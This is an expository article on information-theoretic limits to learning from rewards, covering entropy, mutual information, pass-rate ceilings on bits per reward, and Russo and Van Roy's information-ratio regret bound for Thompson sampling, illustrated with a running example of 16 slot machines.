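# Information-theoretic bounds on how quickly rewards reveal an optimal policy

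## What is there to learn, and how is it counted in bits?

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which a learner chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds and sees a reward only for the action it chose. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, whose odds differ and are unknown to the gambler. Rewards are noisy, so a good machine sometimes pays nothing and a bad one sometimes pays. Each pull spent testing a doubtful machine is one not spent on the machine that looks best so far, and much of the theory concerns this trade-off. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* lists news recommendation, dynamic pricing and ad placement among the ways large technology companies already use bandits.

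A learner faces 16 machines, and each pull pays one coin or nothing. The best machine pays with probability 0.6 and the other fifteen with probability 0.5. The learner knows all of this except which machine is best.

Before the first pull, the learner assigns each machine a probability of being the best, and these probabilities form the prior. With no hints the prior is uniform, at 1/16 or 6.25% for each machine. Suppose the learner pulls machine 3 and a coin drops. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of machine 3 by 0.6 and that of every other machine by 0.5, then rescales them to sum to one. In the resulting distribution, called the posterior, machine 3 has a probability of 7.4%. Had no coin dropped, it would have fallen to 5.1%, so either result of a single noisy pull gives only a little evidence.

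The environment, θ, is everything unknown that determines outcomes and rewards. In this row of machines, it is only which machine is best. The optimal action, A*, is the action with the highest expected reward under the true θ. Bayesian regret is the expected total reward that the learner loses by not playing A* from the start, averaged over the prior. A learner that pulls machines at random picks a wrong one 15 times in 16 and loses a tenth of a coin each time, so its Bayesian regret over 100 rounds is about 9.4 coins. If a reliable tip gives one machine a 90% chance of being the best, and the other fifteen share the remaining 10%, a learner that always plays the favoured machine has a Bayesian regret of 1 coin over 100 rounds. It loses nothing in nine cases out of ten and 10 coins in the other, so a low Bayesian regret does not rule out a large loss in an environment to which the prior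 gave little weight.

A bandit round ends after one action, but most tasks do not. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and it may contain many actions before any reward arrives. The learner therefore needs a policy, a rule for which action to take in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a dialogue agent. A user asks how to replace a light bulb, the agent can ask about the wattage, and what the user writes next depends on everything written before. A policy in that paper is a function from the whole history of actions and observations to a probability for each next action. The optimal policy, π*, takes the place of A*, and the possibilities are counted the same way. An episode with four left-or-right choices has 2⁴ = 16 possible routes. If one route is best and the others are equally good, a learner with no hints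 starts with the same uncertainty as the gambler facing 16 machines.

### Five tools for counting

Entropy measures that ignorance. The entropy of an unknown X is the sum, over its possible values, of each value's probability p times log₂(1/p), and the unit is the bit. Sixteen equally likely machines give log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which matches the four yes-or-no questions that find the best one by halving the row each time. The tip shrinks the entropy a great deal. The favourite contributes 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), about 0.14 bits, and the other fifteen, at one chance in 150 each, contribute 0.1 × log₂ 150, about 0.72. The total is 0.86 bits. (Many theorems use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. One nat is 1.44 bits, so 4 bits is 2.77 nats.)

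Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the expected drop in the entropy of X from observing Y. Suppose the machines have no noise, so that the best one always pays and the others never do. One pull finds the best machine with probability 1/16, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise fifteen candidates remain, with an entropy of 3.91 bits. The average remaining entropy is 3.66 bits, down from 4, so the pull gives 0.34 bits of information.

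The word "expected" matters in that definition because a single observation can leave the learner less sure than before. In the example of the noisy machines with a 90% favourite, if the learner pulls the favourite and no coin drops, the entropy of A* rises from 0.86 to 1.01 bits. If a coin drops, it falls to 0.75 bits. Weighted by the probabilities of the two results, the average entropy falls by less than 0.003 bits. The average entropy after an observation can never be higher than the entropy before it.

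By the chain rule, the information in a sequence of observations is the sum of what each one adds, given the ones before it. With noise-free machines, the first pull gives 0.337 bits and a pull of a different machine next gives 0.331, for a total of 0.669. After fifteen different machines, the total reaches exactly 4 bits, because the learner then knows which machine is best and further pulls add nothing. A learner can never gain more information about A* than H(A*), the initial entropy. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) uses this limit to bound regret.

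Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), measures how far apart two probability distributions are by the average evidence each observation gives for P over Q when P is true. A machine that pays with probability 0.6 differs from one that pays with probability 0.5 by 0.029 bits, so telling them apart takes many pulls. Mutual information is an average of such divergences. For each possible A*, the divergence compares the rewards the learner would see if that machine were best with the rewards it expects overall, and the average is taken over the prior. For a first pull in the noisy row this gives 0.0017 bits, about one two-hundredth of what the same pull yields without noise. Russo and Van Roy point out that an observation is informative about the optimal action only if its distribution depends strongly on which action is optimal.

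By the data processing inequality, computing something from an observation cannot add information to it. If Z is a function of Y, then I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). For example, if each noise-free machine also printed a ticket with the number of the best machine, a learner that read the ticket would gain all 4 bits from one pull, while one that kept only the coin would gain 0.34 bits.

None of this requires the learner to calculate with probabilities. In the framework of Lu and colleagues, the prior describes the uncertainty of the learner's designer. The prior over environments and the learner's rule for acting determine the mutual information between θ and the learner's history D_t. That value limits how much the learner can find out about θ from D_t, however it uses that history.

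### The policy, the reward function and the objective

In the simple row, a learner that finds A* has learned everything there is to know. Usually there is more to know, because the optimal policy is distinct from both the reward function and the trainer's objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains a company's software. The trainer's objective is what the company wants from the software. No one can write that down exactly, so the company uses a reward function, a rule that turns what happened into a number, such as the count of unit tests passed. The optimal policy is the way of working that scores highest under that rule. A learner may find this policy without knowing the rule, or know the full rule and still not know what the company wanted.

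Bits can measure both gaps. Start with the optimal action and the environment. Once θ is settled, so is A* (with some fixed way of breaking ties), which means that learning θ includes learning A*. By the chain rule for entropy,

H(θ) = H(A*) + H(θ | A*),

where H(θ | A*) is the average entropy of θ that remains once the learner knows the optimal action. Entropy is never negative, so H(A*) is never more than H(θ).

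H(θ) can be much larger than H(A*). Suppose each of the fifteen inferior machines instead pays with probability 0.5 or 0.4, with even chances and independently of the others. Identifying the best machine still takes 4 bits, but the other fifteen machines add one bit each, so H(θ) is 19 bits. A learner can play perfectly without those 15 extra bits. If the payout probabilities could be any number between 0 and 1, θ would take infinitely many bits to state exactly, while H(A*) would still be at most 4. It therefore matters which entropy a theorem uses. Russo and Van Roy compare their regret bound, which depends on the entropy of A*, with an earlier bound by Li that depends on the entropy of the mean rewards, and note that Li's quantity is never smaller and can be much larger.

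More pulls do not close the gap between the reward function and the trainer's objective. Marklund and colleagues treat the objective as an unknown, r*, and the reward function as a proxy, r̂, and use the mutual information I(r*; r̂) to measure how much information the proxy carries about the objective. If the agent builds its reward function only from a k-bit message that the designer sends about the objective, then I(r*; r̂) is at most k bits. A thousand yes-or-no judgements on pairs of outcomes picked in advance can therefore put at most 1,000 bits about the objective into the reward function, however large the neural network fitted to them.

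Suppose a trainer wants the learner to play one particular machine in the row, and each of the 16 is equally likely to be the target. The control panel only lets the trainer raise the odds on a block of four neighbouring machines. The objective contains 4 bits, and the reward function conveys 2 of them. A learner that plays for a million rounds will find the right block, but it cannot tell which of the four machines the trainer wants. More generally, the data processing inequality implies that if the rewards are the only thing the learner sees that depends on the trainer's wishes, its history contains no more information about the objective than the reward function does.

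In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give an example of a reward function that omits something important. An engineer, Alice, builds a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass, and rewards it for getting there quickly while keeping off the grass, but she never thinks of lava. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would produce the same behaviour on every terrain Alice considered, so training on those terrains can't distinguish them, and a robot that later meets lava may drive straight in. They propose treating the reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it. In the terms used here, the robot should keep a posterior over the objective even when it knows the reward function completely.

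### Putting the reward rule among the unknowns

The papers that founded this theory do not model a trainer. Russo and Van Roy give the learner a reward function that is "fixed and known" but leave it uncertain about which outcomes each action brings. Their 2017 paper, *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, keeps this setup and uses θ for the unknown part. The setup suits a doctor choosing between drugs, who knows that recovery is good but not which drug brings it about. A system in training is often in roughly the opposite position, because it knows exactly what answer it gave but not the rule by which someone will score it.

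We can cover this case by splitting each outcome into two parts, what happened (x) and a score s = f(x), where f is the trainer's rule, which the learner does not know. The known reward function then returns s, and f becomes part of θ, along with whatever else is unknown about how actions lead to outcomes. Lu and colleagues allow for this when they remark that a reward signal may form part of the observation, with the reward function taking its value from there.

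The theorems still hold in this setting because their proofs don't depend on the source of the uncertainty in θ. The proofs require a finite set of actions, rewards within a bounded range (which can be arranged by rescaling the scores), and outcomes that, given θ, are independent across rounds and have the same distribution in each. The last condition holds as long as the trainer doesn't change the scoring rule partway through.

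The 16 machines can be identical boxes, with a trainer who has secretly decided which of them pays 0.6. The learner still starts with 4 bits of uncertainty, and a first pull is still worth 0.0017 bits. The same is true in the linear case. In one example from Russo and Van Roy's 2014 paper, each action has a list of known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those features. The learner sees only rewards and must infer the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write a designer's reward function in the same form, as weights multiplied by features of what the robot did. The unknown weights in the bandit can thus represent a grader's private weighting of, say, accuracy, length and tone, and the regret bound still holds.

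After this change, A* still means the best action under the reward function. θ reflects the trainer's objective only to the extent that the scoring rule depends on it. In the crude control panel example, the theorems therefore bound how fast a learner finds the right block of four machines, but they don't cover which of the four the trainer wanted.

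## How much can a single reward tell the learner?

In a bandit, the learner gets information about θ only from the rewards it sees. A limit on the information in each reward therefore also limits how fast the learner can learn.

In round t the learner chooses an action A_t in light of its history D_{t−1} and then receives a reward R_t. The chain rule splits what the whole history reveals about θ into one term per round:

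I(θ; D_T) = Σ_t I(θ; R_t | D_{t−1}, A_t).

The actions add nothing to this sum. The learner bases each choice on its history, perhaps with a private coin toss, and neither gives it any new information about θ. Each remaining term is a difference between two entropies:

I(θ; R_t | D_{t−1}, A_t) = H(R_t | D_{t−1}, A_t) − H(R_t | D_{t−1}, A_t, θ).

The first entropy measures how unpredictable the reward is to the learner, and the second measures the noise that would remain if the learner knew θ. When rewards take a finite number of values, the second entropy is never negative, so the rewards together contain at most as much information about θ as the sum of their entropies, each conditioned on the past. A pass/fail reward has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so T of them reveal at most T bits about θ.

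### The ceiling at different pass rates

A pass/fail reward has 1 bit of entropy only when the learner considers both results equally likely. If it expects a pass with probability p, the entropy is p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)). Singling out one of about a million equally likely policies takes 20 bits. The last column of the table is 20 bits divided by this entropy, which is the smallest number of episodes in which any learner could be sure of the best policy.

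| Pass rate | Most that one reward can reveal | Fewest episodes for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 20 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 43 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 248 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 1,754 |

The limit is symmetric around a 50% pass rate, so a learner that passes 90% of the time gets at most 0.47 bits per reward, the same as one that passes 10% of the time. If the pass rate changes during training, the average rate over the whole run still gives an upper limit, because the entropy curve is concave and variation around the average can only lower the total.

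The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, explains the low values by how surprising each outcome is. At a 1% pass rate, a pass gives up to 6.6 bits but comes once in a hundred tries, while each failure gives about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08. A learner that sees the correct answer after every try would get the 6.6 bits each time. Patel suggests this is why self-play, in which a system trains against a copy of itself, has worked so well, since an equally strong opponent keeps the win rate near 50%. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article on fine-tuning language models from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that a policy that never earns reward learns nothing, because a constant reward has zero entropy.

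Finer scores raise the ceiling. A ten-point grade can reveal up to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A score on a continuous scale can take infinitely many values, so only noise limits its information. Suppose the reward is the action's true average plus normally distributed noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the learner's beliefs about that average, divided by the variance of the noise. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal has the highest entropy, and subtracting the entropy of the noise gives a ceiling of

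½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio).

A signal-to-noise ratio of 3 allows at most 1 bit per reward, a ratio of 1 allows half a bit, and a ratio of 0.01 allows 0.007 bits.

Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010), in *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, show how much noise matters with an example. An algorithm searches for an unknown point θ between 0 and 1, where a curve reaches its minimum. Each query returns the curve's value and slope at a point the algorithm chooses. Without noise, one query is enough, because the slope at 0 is exactly −θ. With normal noise of variance σ², the number of queries needed to come within ε of the minimum value grows in proportion to σ²/ε.

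### Why most rewards fall far short of the ceiling

A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy but reveals nothing about anything else. Real feedback can come close to this. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a person who compares two answers with limited attention. In the model, as attention falls to zero, the person's choice becomes a fair coin toss, even if one answer is much better than the other. The paper also analyses 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, a third of the one-bit maximum for a choice between two options.

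A reward gives the learner far less information when the difference between actions is small. Suppose an action passes either 55% or 50% of the time, and the learner must find out which. A pass multiplies the odds in favour of 55% by 1.1, and a failure multiplies them by 0.9. On a logarithmic scale these are steps of +0.095 and −0.105 nats, which nearly cancel. If the true rate is 55%, the average step is 0.55 × 0.095 − 0.45 × 0.105, or about 0.005 nats (0.007 bits). A learner that starts with even odds and stops once it is 99% sure needs about 900 tries on average.

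The average information from one try shrinks with the square of the gap. For pass/fail rewards, *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) gives a lower limit of 2 × gap² on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and an upper limit of gap²/(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the better action's pass rate. Telling a 60% action from a 50% one with 99% confidence therefore takes about 220 tries, and telling a 51% action from a 50% one takes about 22,500. The pass rates also matter, even when the gap is the same. A try gives nearly 0.06 nats when the true rate is 6% and the alternative is 1%, almost twelve times as much as when the rates are 55% and 50%, because a pass is so unlikely under the 1% alternative.

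The number of tries a learner needs also depends on whether it can decide when to stop. In *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) study a learner looking for the better of two actions with normal rewards, when it knows both averages but not which belongs to which. If it may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, it needs about 2σ²/gap² × log(1/δ) tries to keep the chance of error at δ. If it must choose the number of tries beforehand, it needs about four times as many when δ is very small. (At δ = 1% and a gap of five points, the ratio is smaller, with about 900 tries against 2,200.) For normal rewards, the advantage of stopping early disappears when the learner doesn't know the two averages.

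With more than two actions, the learner has to repeat this work for each. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), finding the best of K actions takes around K/gap² tries. The textbook describes a simple method that gets close to this, in which the learner tries all remaining actions in turn and drops any whose plausible range of averages lies entirely below another's. The learner drops a bad action after trying it roughly (log T)/gap² times.

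### The fewest episodes that could be enough

To be certain of the optimal action, a learner must gain all H(A*) bits. This gives a floor on the number of episodes T:

T ≥ H(A*) / (most bits that one reward can reveal).

If each pull could reveal up to 1 bit, the learner would need at least 4 pulls to find the best of the 16 machines from the previous section. That floor is far too low because it ignores the noise in the rewards. With noise included, a pull reveals at most 0.0073 bits, when the learner is evenly split on whether the machine it pulls is the one that pays 0.6. This raises the floor to about 550 pulls, which is still too low, since the first pull reveals only 0.0017 bits. By Fano's inequality, a learner that accepts occasional mistakes needs somewhat fewer bits.

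The 0.0073 bits are the capacity of a noisy channel. In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an unreliable output, and its capacity is the most information that one use can transmit. Here the input is the machine's true payout rate and the output is the coin. Raginsky and Rakhlin built a theory of optimisation on this view. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin had studied in the 1970s how many queries an algorithm needs to minimise an unknown convex (bowl-shaped) function, and had proved their limits by constructing awkward functions for each case. Raginsky and Rakhlin instead imagine that nature picks one of N functions at random. The functions give nearly identical answers to any query, but a good solution to one is a bad solution to the others. An algorithm that reliably solves the problem must therefore have identified the function, which takes roughly log N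 of information. Dividing by the capacity C of a single answer gives their bound. An algorithm that fails with probability at most δ needs at least

((1 − δ) log N − log 2) / C

queries. The proof uses the same chain rule as above, including the step in which the algorithm's own choices drop out. Thinking Machines cites an earlier version of this work for its own argument about policy-gradient training, in which the update depends on the reward function only through a single number per episode.

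How close a learner gets to the lower bound on trials depends on what each trial can test. For example, a panel might have 20 on/off switches, one secret correct setting, and a lamp that gives a pass/fail reward. If the lamp lights when a switch the learner chooses is right, each trial halves the number of possible settings, and 20 trials are enough. If it lights only when all 20 switches are right, each failure rules out only one setting, and the learner may need 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 trials. A thousand failures in a row would then remove only 0.0014 bits of uncertainty.

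Yueksel (2026) proves this worst case in *Verification with Transfer* for any verifier that only accepts or rejects complete answers. With no hints, the learner's chance of success after n attempts at a k-bit answer is at most (n + 1)/2ᵏ. For the panel, that is about 0.1% after a thousand attempts. Each well-chosen bit from easier, related tasks halves the number of attempts, so ten such bits would reduce the panel's trials from 1,048,575 to 1,023.

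The same difficulty appears when a learner sorts items into categories. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026), the learner proposes a complete labelling rule and is shown an item that the rule labels wrongly, but not that item's correct label. Since each reply excludes only one label for one item, the number of queries needed grows a little faster than the number of possible labels.

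### How quickly the remaining error falls

Information per trial can also fall as learning proceeds. Raginsky and Rakhlin prove a "law of diminishing returns" for a class of smooth, strongly curved functions with normally distributed noise in the answers to queries. As an algorithm approaches the minimum, the slope flattens while the noise stays the same, so the information in each answer falls in proportion to the remaining error. An algorithm that must keep improving steadily therefore can't reduce its error faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of queries. An algorithm that can gather information far from the minimum and commit only at the end may escape this limit. For fourth-power curves, the lower bound on queries is much higher for steadily improving algorithms than for algorithms in general.

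Error falls faster when there are only finitely many possibilities, and when a fixed source keeps supplying independent observations. In this setting the relevant quantity is Chernoff information. For two possible distributions P and Q, it is

C(P, Q) = −log min_s Σ_x P(x)^s Q(x)^{1−s}, with s between 0 and 1.

*Chernoff information of exponential families* (2011) explains that after n observations, the best possible decision between P and Q is wrong with a probability that shrinks roughly like e^(−nC), where C is the Chernoff information. *On the Complexity of A/B Testing* (2014) gives a more intuitive definition, in which one distribution lies equally far from P and Q, and C is its divergence from either one. Between pass rates of 50% and 55%, that distribution has a pass rate of about 52.5%, and C is 0.00125 nats. This is a quarter of the 0.005 nats calculated earlier, which is why choosing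 the number of tries beforehand takes four times as many tries as stopping early.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems*, extend this from two possibilities to any finite decision problem in which a learner sees n independent observations and then acts once. They prove that the lowest achievable Bayesian regret falls exponentially with n, unless one action is best in every possible environment. The rate is the smallest Chernoff information among sets of possible environments that share no optimal action. The learner doesn't have to distinguish environments that call for the same action, such as those that differ only in what the inferior machines pay.

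The long-run rate at which regret falls doesn't depend on the prior or on how bad each mistake is. Suppose the learner sees one coin toss from each of the 16 machines in every round and must name the best machine at the end. Any two candidates for the best machine differ by 0.010 nats of Chernoff information per round, so in the long run the regret halves about every 68 rounds. A tip that makes one machine a 90% favourite lowers the regret at the start, but the regret still takes about 68 rounds to halve. The result doesn't directly cover a learner that chooses which machine to pull, since its choices affect what it observes.

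### Information that doesn't come from rewards

The ceiling applies to rewards alone. When an episode also shows the learner states, error messages or replies from a user, each round's term in the chain rule becomes the information in the reward and these observations together, and the ceiling rises. For example, a pass/fail verdict on a program contains at most 1 bit, but the log of a failed run may show which line went wrong. Patel makes this point about an entrepreneur, who learns mostly from what happened along the way and very little from whether the company succeeded. Thinking Machines notes that its one-number argument may apply only to policy-gradient methods, and that a learner that trains itself to predict its observations could extract more from each episode.

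A person's feedback contains more information than their choice alone. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing found that a choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was (0.0001 bits), while the time the person took to decide carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

In the setup from the previous section, the learner sees what happened, x, and a score s = f(x), where f is the trainer's rule. If its initial beliefs about f are independent of its beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes, it learns only how actions lead to outcomes from seeing x, and everything it learns about f comes from the scores. A robot may learn a great deal about doors and floors from ten thousand camera frames before it gets a pass or a fail, but that episode adds at most 1 bit to what it knows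 about the trainer's rule.

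## How are a learner's losses tied to the information it gains?

A learner loses reward to gain information, because it can only find the best of the 16 machines by pulling machines that are probably not the best. Russo and Van Roy proved that, for a learner using a rule called Thompson sampling, the expected loss in a round can be high only if the expected information gain about A* is also high. The learner can gain at most H(A*) in total, so its total loss is also limited.

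### Thompson sampling

W. R. Thompson proposed the rule in 1933 for clinical trials that compare two treatments. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner draws one possible environment θ at random from its current posterior.
2. It plays the action that would be best if that draw were the true environment.
3. It observes the outcome and updates the posterior with Bayes' rule.

As a result, the learner plays each action with exactly the posterior probability that it is optimal. In the row of 16 machines, it starts by pulling a machine at random. If it pulls machine 3 and a coin drops, it pulls machine 3 again with probability 7.4% and each of the others with probability 6.2%.

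*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares three ways for a learner to choose among three actions. The learner has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only a few times, with a success rate of around 0.4. If it always played the action with the best record, it would play action 1 forever and never find out whether action 3 is better. If it set aside some rounds for random trials, it would try action 2 as often as action 3 in those rounds, although action 2 is almost certainly worse than action 1. Thompson sampling plays action 1 about 82% of the time, action 3 about 18% of the time and action 2 almost never.

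### The information ratio

Let Δ_t be the expected regret of round t given the history D_{t−1}, and let g_t be the information gain of that round, which is the mutual information between A* and what the learner is about to observe, given the same history. The information ratio is

Γ_t = Δ_t² / g_t.

g_t is measured in nats to keep the constants simple. In the first round with 16 machines, Thompson sampling picks a wrong machine with probability 15/16, so Δ₁ is 0.094 coins. The pull gives 0.0017 bits of information, or 0.0012 nats, so the ratio Δ₁²/g₁ is about 7.4.

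The ratio squares the regret because information shrinks with the square of the gap between the actions' average rewards. If the best machine paid 0.51 instead of 0.6, a wrong pull would lose a tenth as much reward and a pull would give about a hundredth of the information. The ratio would still be about 7.5, so it measures how hard the problem is to explore, regardless of the size of the gap.

### The regret bound

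Suppose Γ_t never exceeds some number Γ. Russo and Van Roy's theorem is that the Bayesian regret over T rounds is at most

√(Γ × H(A*) × T).

The proof starts from the definition of the ratio, which gives Δ_t = √(Γ_t g_t) ≤ √Γ × √g_t. Bayesian regret is the expected sum of the Δ_t, so

Regret(T) ≤ √Γ × E[Σ_t √g_t].

The next step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The sum of T square roots is at most the square root of T times the sum of the numbers under them, with equality when all the numbers are the same. (For example, √1 + √9 = 4, while √(2 × 10) = 4.47.) The inequality still holds after averaging over the possible histories, so

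Regret(T) ≤ √(Γ × T × E[Σ_t g_t]).

By the chain rule, the expected information gains of the separate rounds add up to the information in the whole history:

E[Σ_t g_t] = I(A*; D_T).

Finally, I(A*; D_T) can't exceed the initial entropy H(A*), and putting this into the previous inequality gives the theorem.

These steps use only one fact about Thompson sampling, that its ratio has a known limit. In their later work on information-directed sampling, Russo and Van Roy state the result for any way of choosing actions. They also show that Γ can be the average expected ratio over the T rounds, so a few rounds with a high ratio raise the bound on losses only slightly.

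### Why the ratio is at most K/2

The theorem is useful only with an upper limit on Γ. For Thompson sampling with K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy show that Γ_t is at most K/2 in every round, regardless of the prior or what the learner has seen.

Write p_a for the learner's current probability that action a is optimal, m_a for the expected reward of a, and m_{a|b} for the expected reward of a if b is the optimal action. The optimal action earns Σ_a p_a m_{a|a} on average. Thompson sampling plays a with probability p_a, and its random draw reveals nothing about which action is really best, so it earns Σ_a p_a m_a. The expected regret is the difference:

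Δ = Σ_a p_a (m_{a|a} − m_a).

This sum has K terms, and by Cauchy-Schwarz its square is at most K times the sum of the squared terms:

Δ² ≤ K Σ_a p_a² (m_{a|a} − m_a)².

Each term on the right compares what the learner expects from a with what it would expect if a were optimal. Adding the same comparison for every other possible optimal action b can only increase the total, since squares are never negative:

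Δ² ≤ K Σ_a Σ_b p_a p_b (m_{a|b} − m_a)².

Pinsker's inequality then turns differences in average reward into information. For rewards between 0 and 1, the squared difference between two averages is at most half the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions behind them, in nats. For payout rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the squared difference is 0.0100 and half the divergence is 0.0101, so little is lost here. For each action a, the average of these divergences over b is the mutual information between A* and the outcome of a. Averaging again over the actions that Thompson sampling might play gives the information gain of the round, g. Therefore

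Δ² ≤ (K/2) × g,

and the ratio is at most K/2.

For 16 machines the limit is 8, so the first-round value of 7.4 is close to the worst case. The limit depends on the number of actions because pulling one machine may reveal almost nothing about the others. The ratio is smaller in problems where actions are related.

### The 16 machines over 10,000 rounds

With a uniform prior, H(A*) is 4 bits, or 2.77 nats, and the bound is √(8 × 2.77 × 10,000), or about 471 coins. Pulling machines at random for 10,000 rounds would lose about 938 coins. Each wrong pull costs a tenth of a coin, so Thompson sampling makes at most about 4,700 wrong pulls on average. Four times as many rounds would only double the bound, so the bound on the average loss per round falls in proportion to 1/√T.

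If a tip gives one machine a 90% chance of being the best, H(A*) falls to 0.86 bits, or 0.60 nats, and the bound falls to about 218 coins. A designer with old data can use the theorem to estimate what that data is worth before the learner makes any new pulls.

The bound can be far above the true loss. In the example with the tip, always playing the favourite loses only 100 coins on average over 10,000 rounds, and the theorem guarantees that Thompson sampling does better than always playing the favourite only after about 48,000 rounds. Much of the gap comes from using 8 for Γ, since the actual ratio in the first round with the tip is about 0.2. Russo and Van Roy's simulations of information-directed sampling also tested Thompson sampling on ten machines whose payout rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It lost 28.1 coins on average over 1,000 rounds, while the bound for that problem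 is about 107.

The theorem also concerns only the average over the prior. As *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) points out for a bound of this kind, it does not show how well the method does on an individual problem.

### From losses back to information

The last step of the proof replaced the information the learner gained, I(A*; D_T), with its upper limit, H(A*). Without that step, the inequality reads Regret(T)² ≤ Γ × T × I(A*; D_T), and rearranging it gives

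I(A*; D_T) ≥ Regret(T)² / (ΓT).

A learner with an information ratio of at most Γ that has lost a given amount, on average, must therefore have gained at least this many nats about A*. For the 16 machines and 10,000 rounds, ΓT is 80,000:

| Expected loss (coins) | Least information gained about A* |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 bits |
| 200 | 0.72 bits |
| 300 | 1.6 bits |
| 400 | 2.9 bits |
| 471 | 4 bits |

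An expected loss above 471 coins is impossible for Thompson sampling here, because it would require more information than there is.

The inequality applies only to learners whose ratio is bounded. A learner that pulls machine 1 in every round loses 938 coins on average, and with Γ = 8 the inequality would require it to gain 11 nats, or about 16 bits. But it can learn only whether machine 1 is the best, which is at most 0.34 bits of information. Once it is nearly sure that machine 1 is inferior, each pull still loses a tenth of a coin on average and reveals almost nothing, so its ratio grows without limit. A large loss is therefore evidence of learning only if the learner stops playing actions it has ruled out.

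The inequality also does not imply that losing more is a good way to learn more. In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024) simulated three algorithms on eight machines, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.55 and the rest with probability 0.45. The algorithms that gained information faster also lost less. This is consistent with the theorem, because a learner that identifies the best machine early plays the worse machines in fewer rounds. The theorem sets a minimum on the information gained for a given loss, and an efficient learner can gain far more than that minimum.

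### What the bound implies about speed

The lower bounds in the previous section gave a minimum number of episodes for finding the best action. The regret bound instead limits the total reward lost while learning, and it doesn't determine when the learner identifies that action.

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) shows that the squared expected regret of each round, summed over an unlimited number of rounds, totals at most 2Kσ²H(A*) in expectation, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ can be ½, so the limit is (K/2) × H(A*), or about 22 for the 16 machines with a uniform prior. Each round in which the learner has at least a 50% chance of picking a wrong machine adds at least 0.05², or 0.0025, to the total. There can therefore be at most about 8,900 such rounds on average, even if the learner plays forever. The bound doesn't fix when these rounds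 happen, because a run of unlucky rewards can make the learner less certain of a machine it had almost settled on.

A learner can also have low regret because the best machine is barely better than the others. If the best machine paid 0.501 and the others 0.5, no learner's regret could exceed 10 coins in 10,000 rounds. In those rounds, a learner would gain at most about 0.007 of the 4 bits, and finding the best machine would take millions of pulls.

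Low regret can also come from a good prior. If a tip about the best machine is 99.9% reliable, H(A*) is only 0.015 bits, so the learner can gain at most that much information about A*. Its regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 29 coins, and always playing the favourite would lose 1 coin on average. An observer who saw only the rewards could not tell whether the learner had found the best machine through its own pulls or had known it from the beginning.

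The bound's √T growth is eventually too pessimistic for a learner that knows enough about the payouts in advance. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, study a learner that knows the best machine's payout and a minimum gap between it and every other machine, but not which machine is best. They prove that the regret of Thompson sampling then stays below a fixed limit, however long it plays. For two machines, when the learner knows the exact gap between them, the limit is gap + 578/gap, or about 5,800 coins for a gap of a tenth. They did not try to reduce the constant, and the √T bound for two machines exceeds 5,800 coins only after about 48 million rounds.

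### Bounds that ignore the prior

Russo and Van Roy distinguish between two kinds of prior knowledge. Hard knowledge determines which environments are possible, such as that rewards lie between 0 and 1 or that there are 16 machines. Soft knowledge makes some of the possible environments more likely than others. Nearly all earlier regret bounds depended only on hard knowledge, so they were the same for a learner with a reliable tip and one without.

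*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved that Thompson sampling's losses grow at most in proportion to √(KT ln T). Russo and Van Roy's *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) used confidence intervals to prove bounds of this kind for any prior. Bubeck and Liu state Russo and Van Roy's bound for K actions as 5√(KT log T). They then removed the logarithm by proving that Thompson sampling loses at most 14√(KT) under every prior. They also noted that under some priors every algorithm loses at least √(KT)/20, so no upper bound that covers all priors can grow more slowly than √(KT).

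Their bound has no entropy term, which helps when there are very many actions and the prior is uniform, because H(A*) is then ln K and the entropy bound grows like √(KT ln K). With a constant as large as 14, though, this advantage is only theoretical, because the entropy bound is lower until H(A*) reaches 392 nats (about 566 bits).

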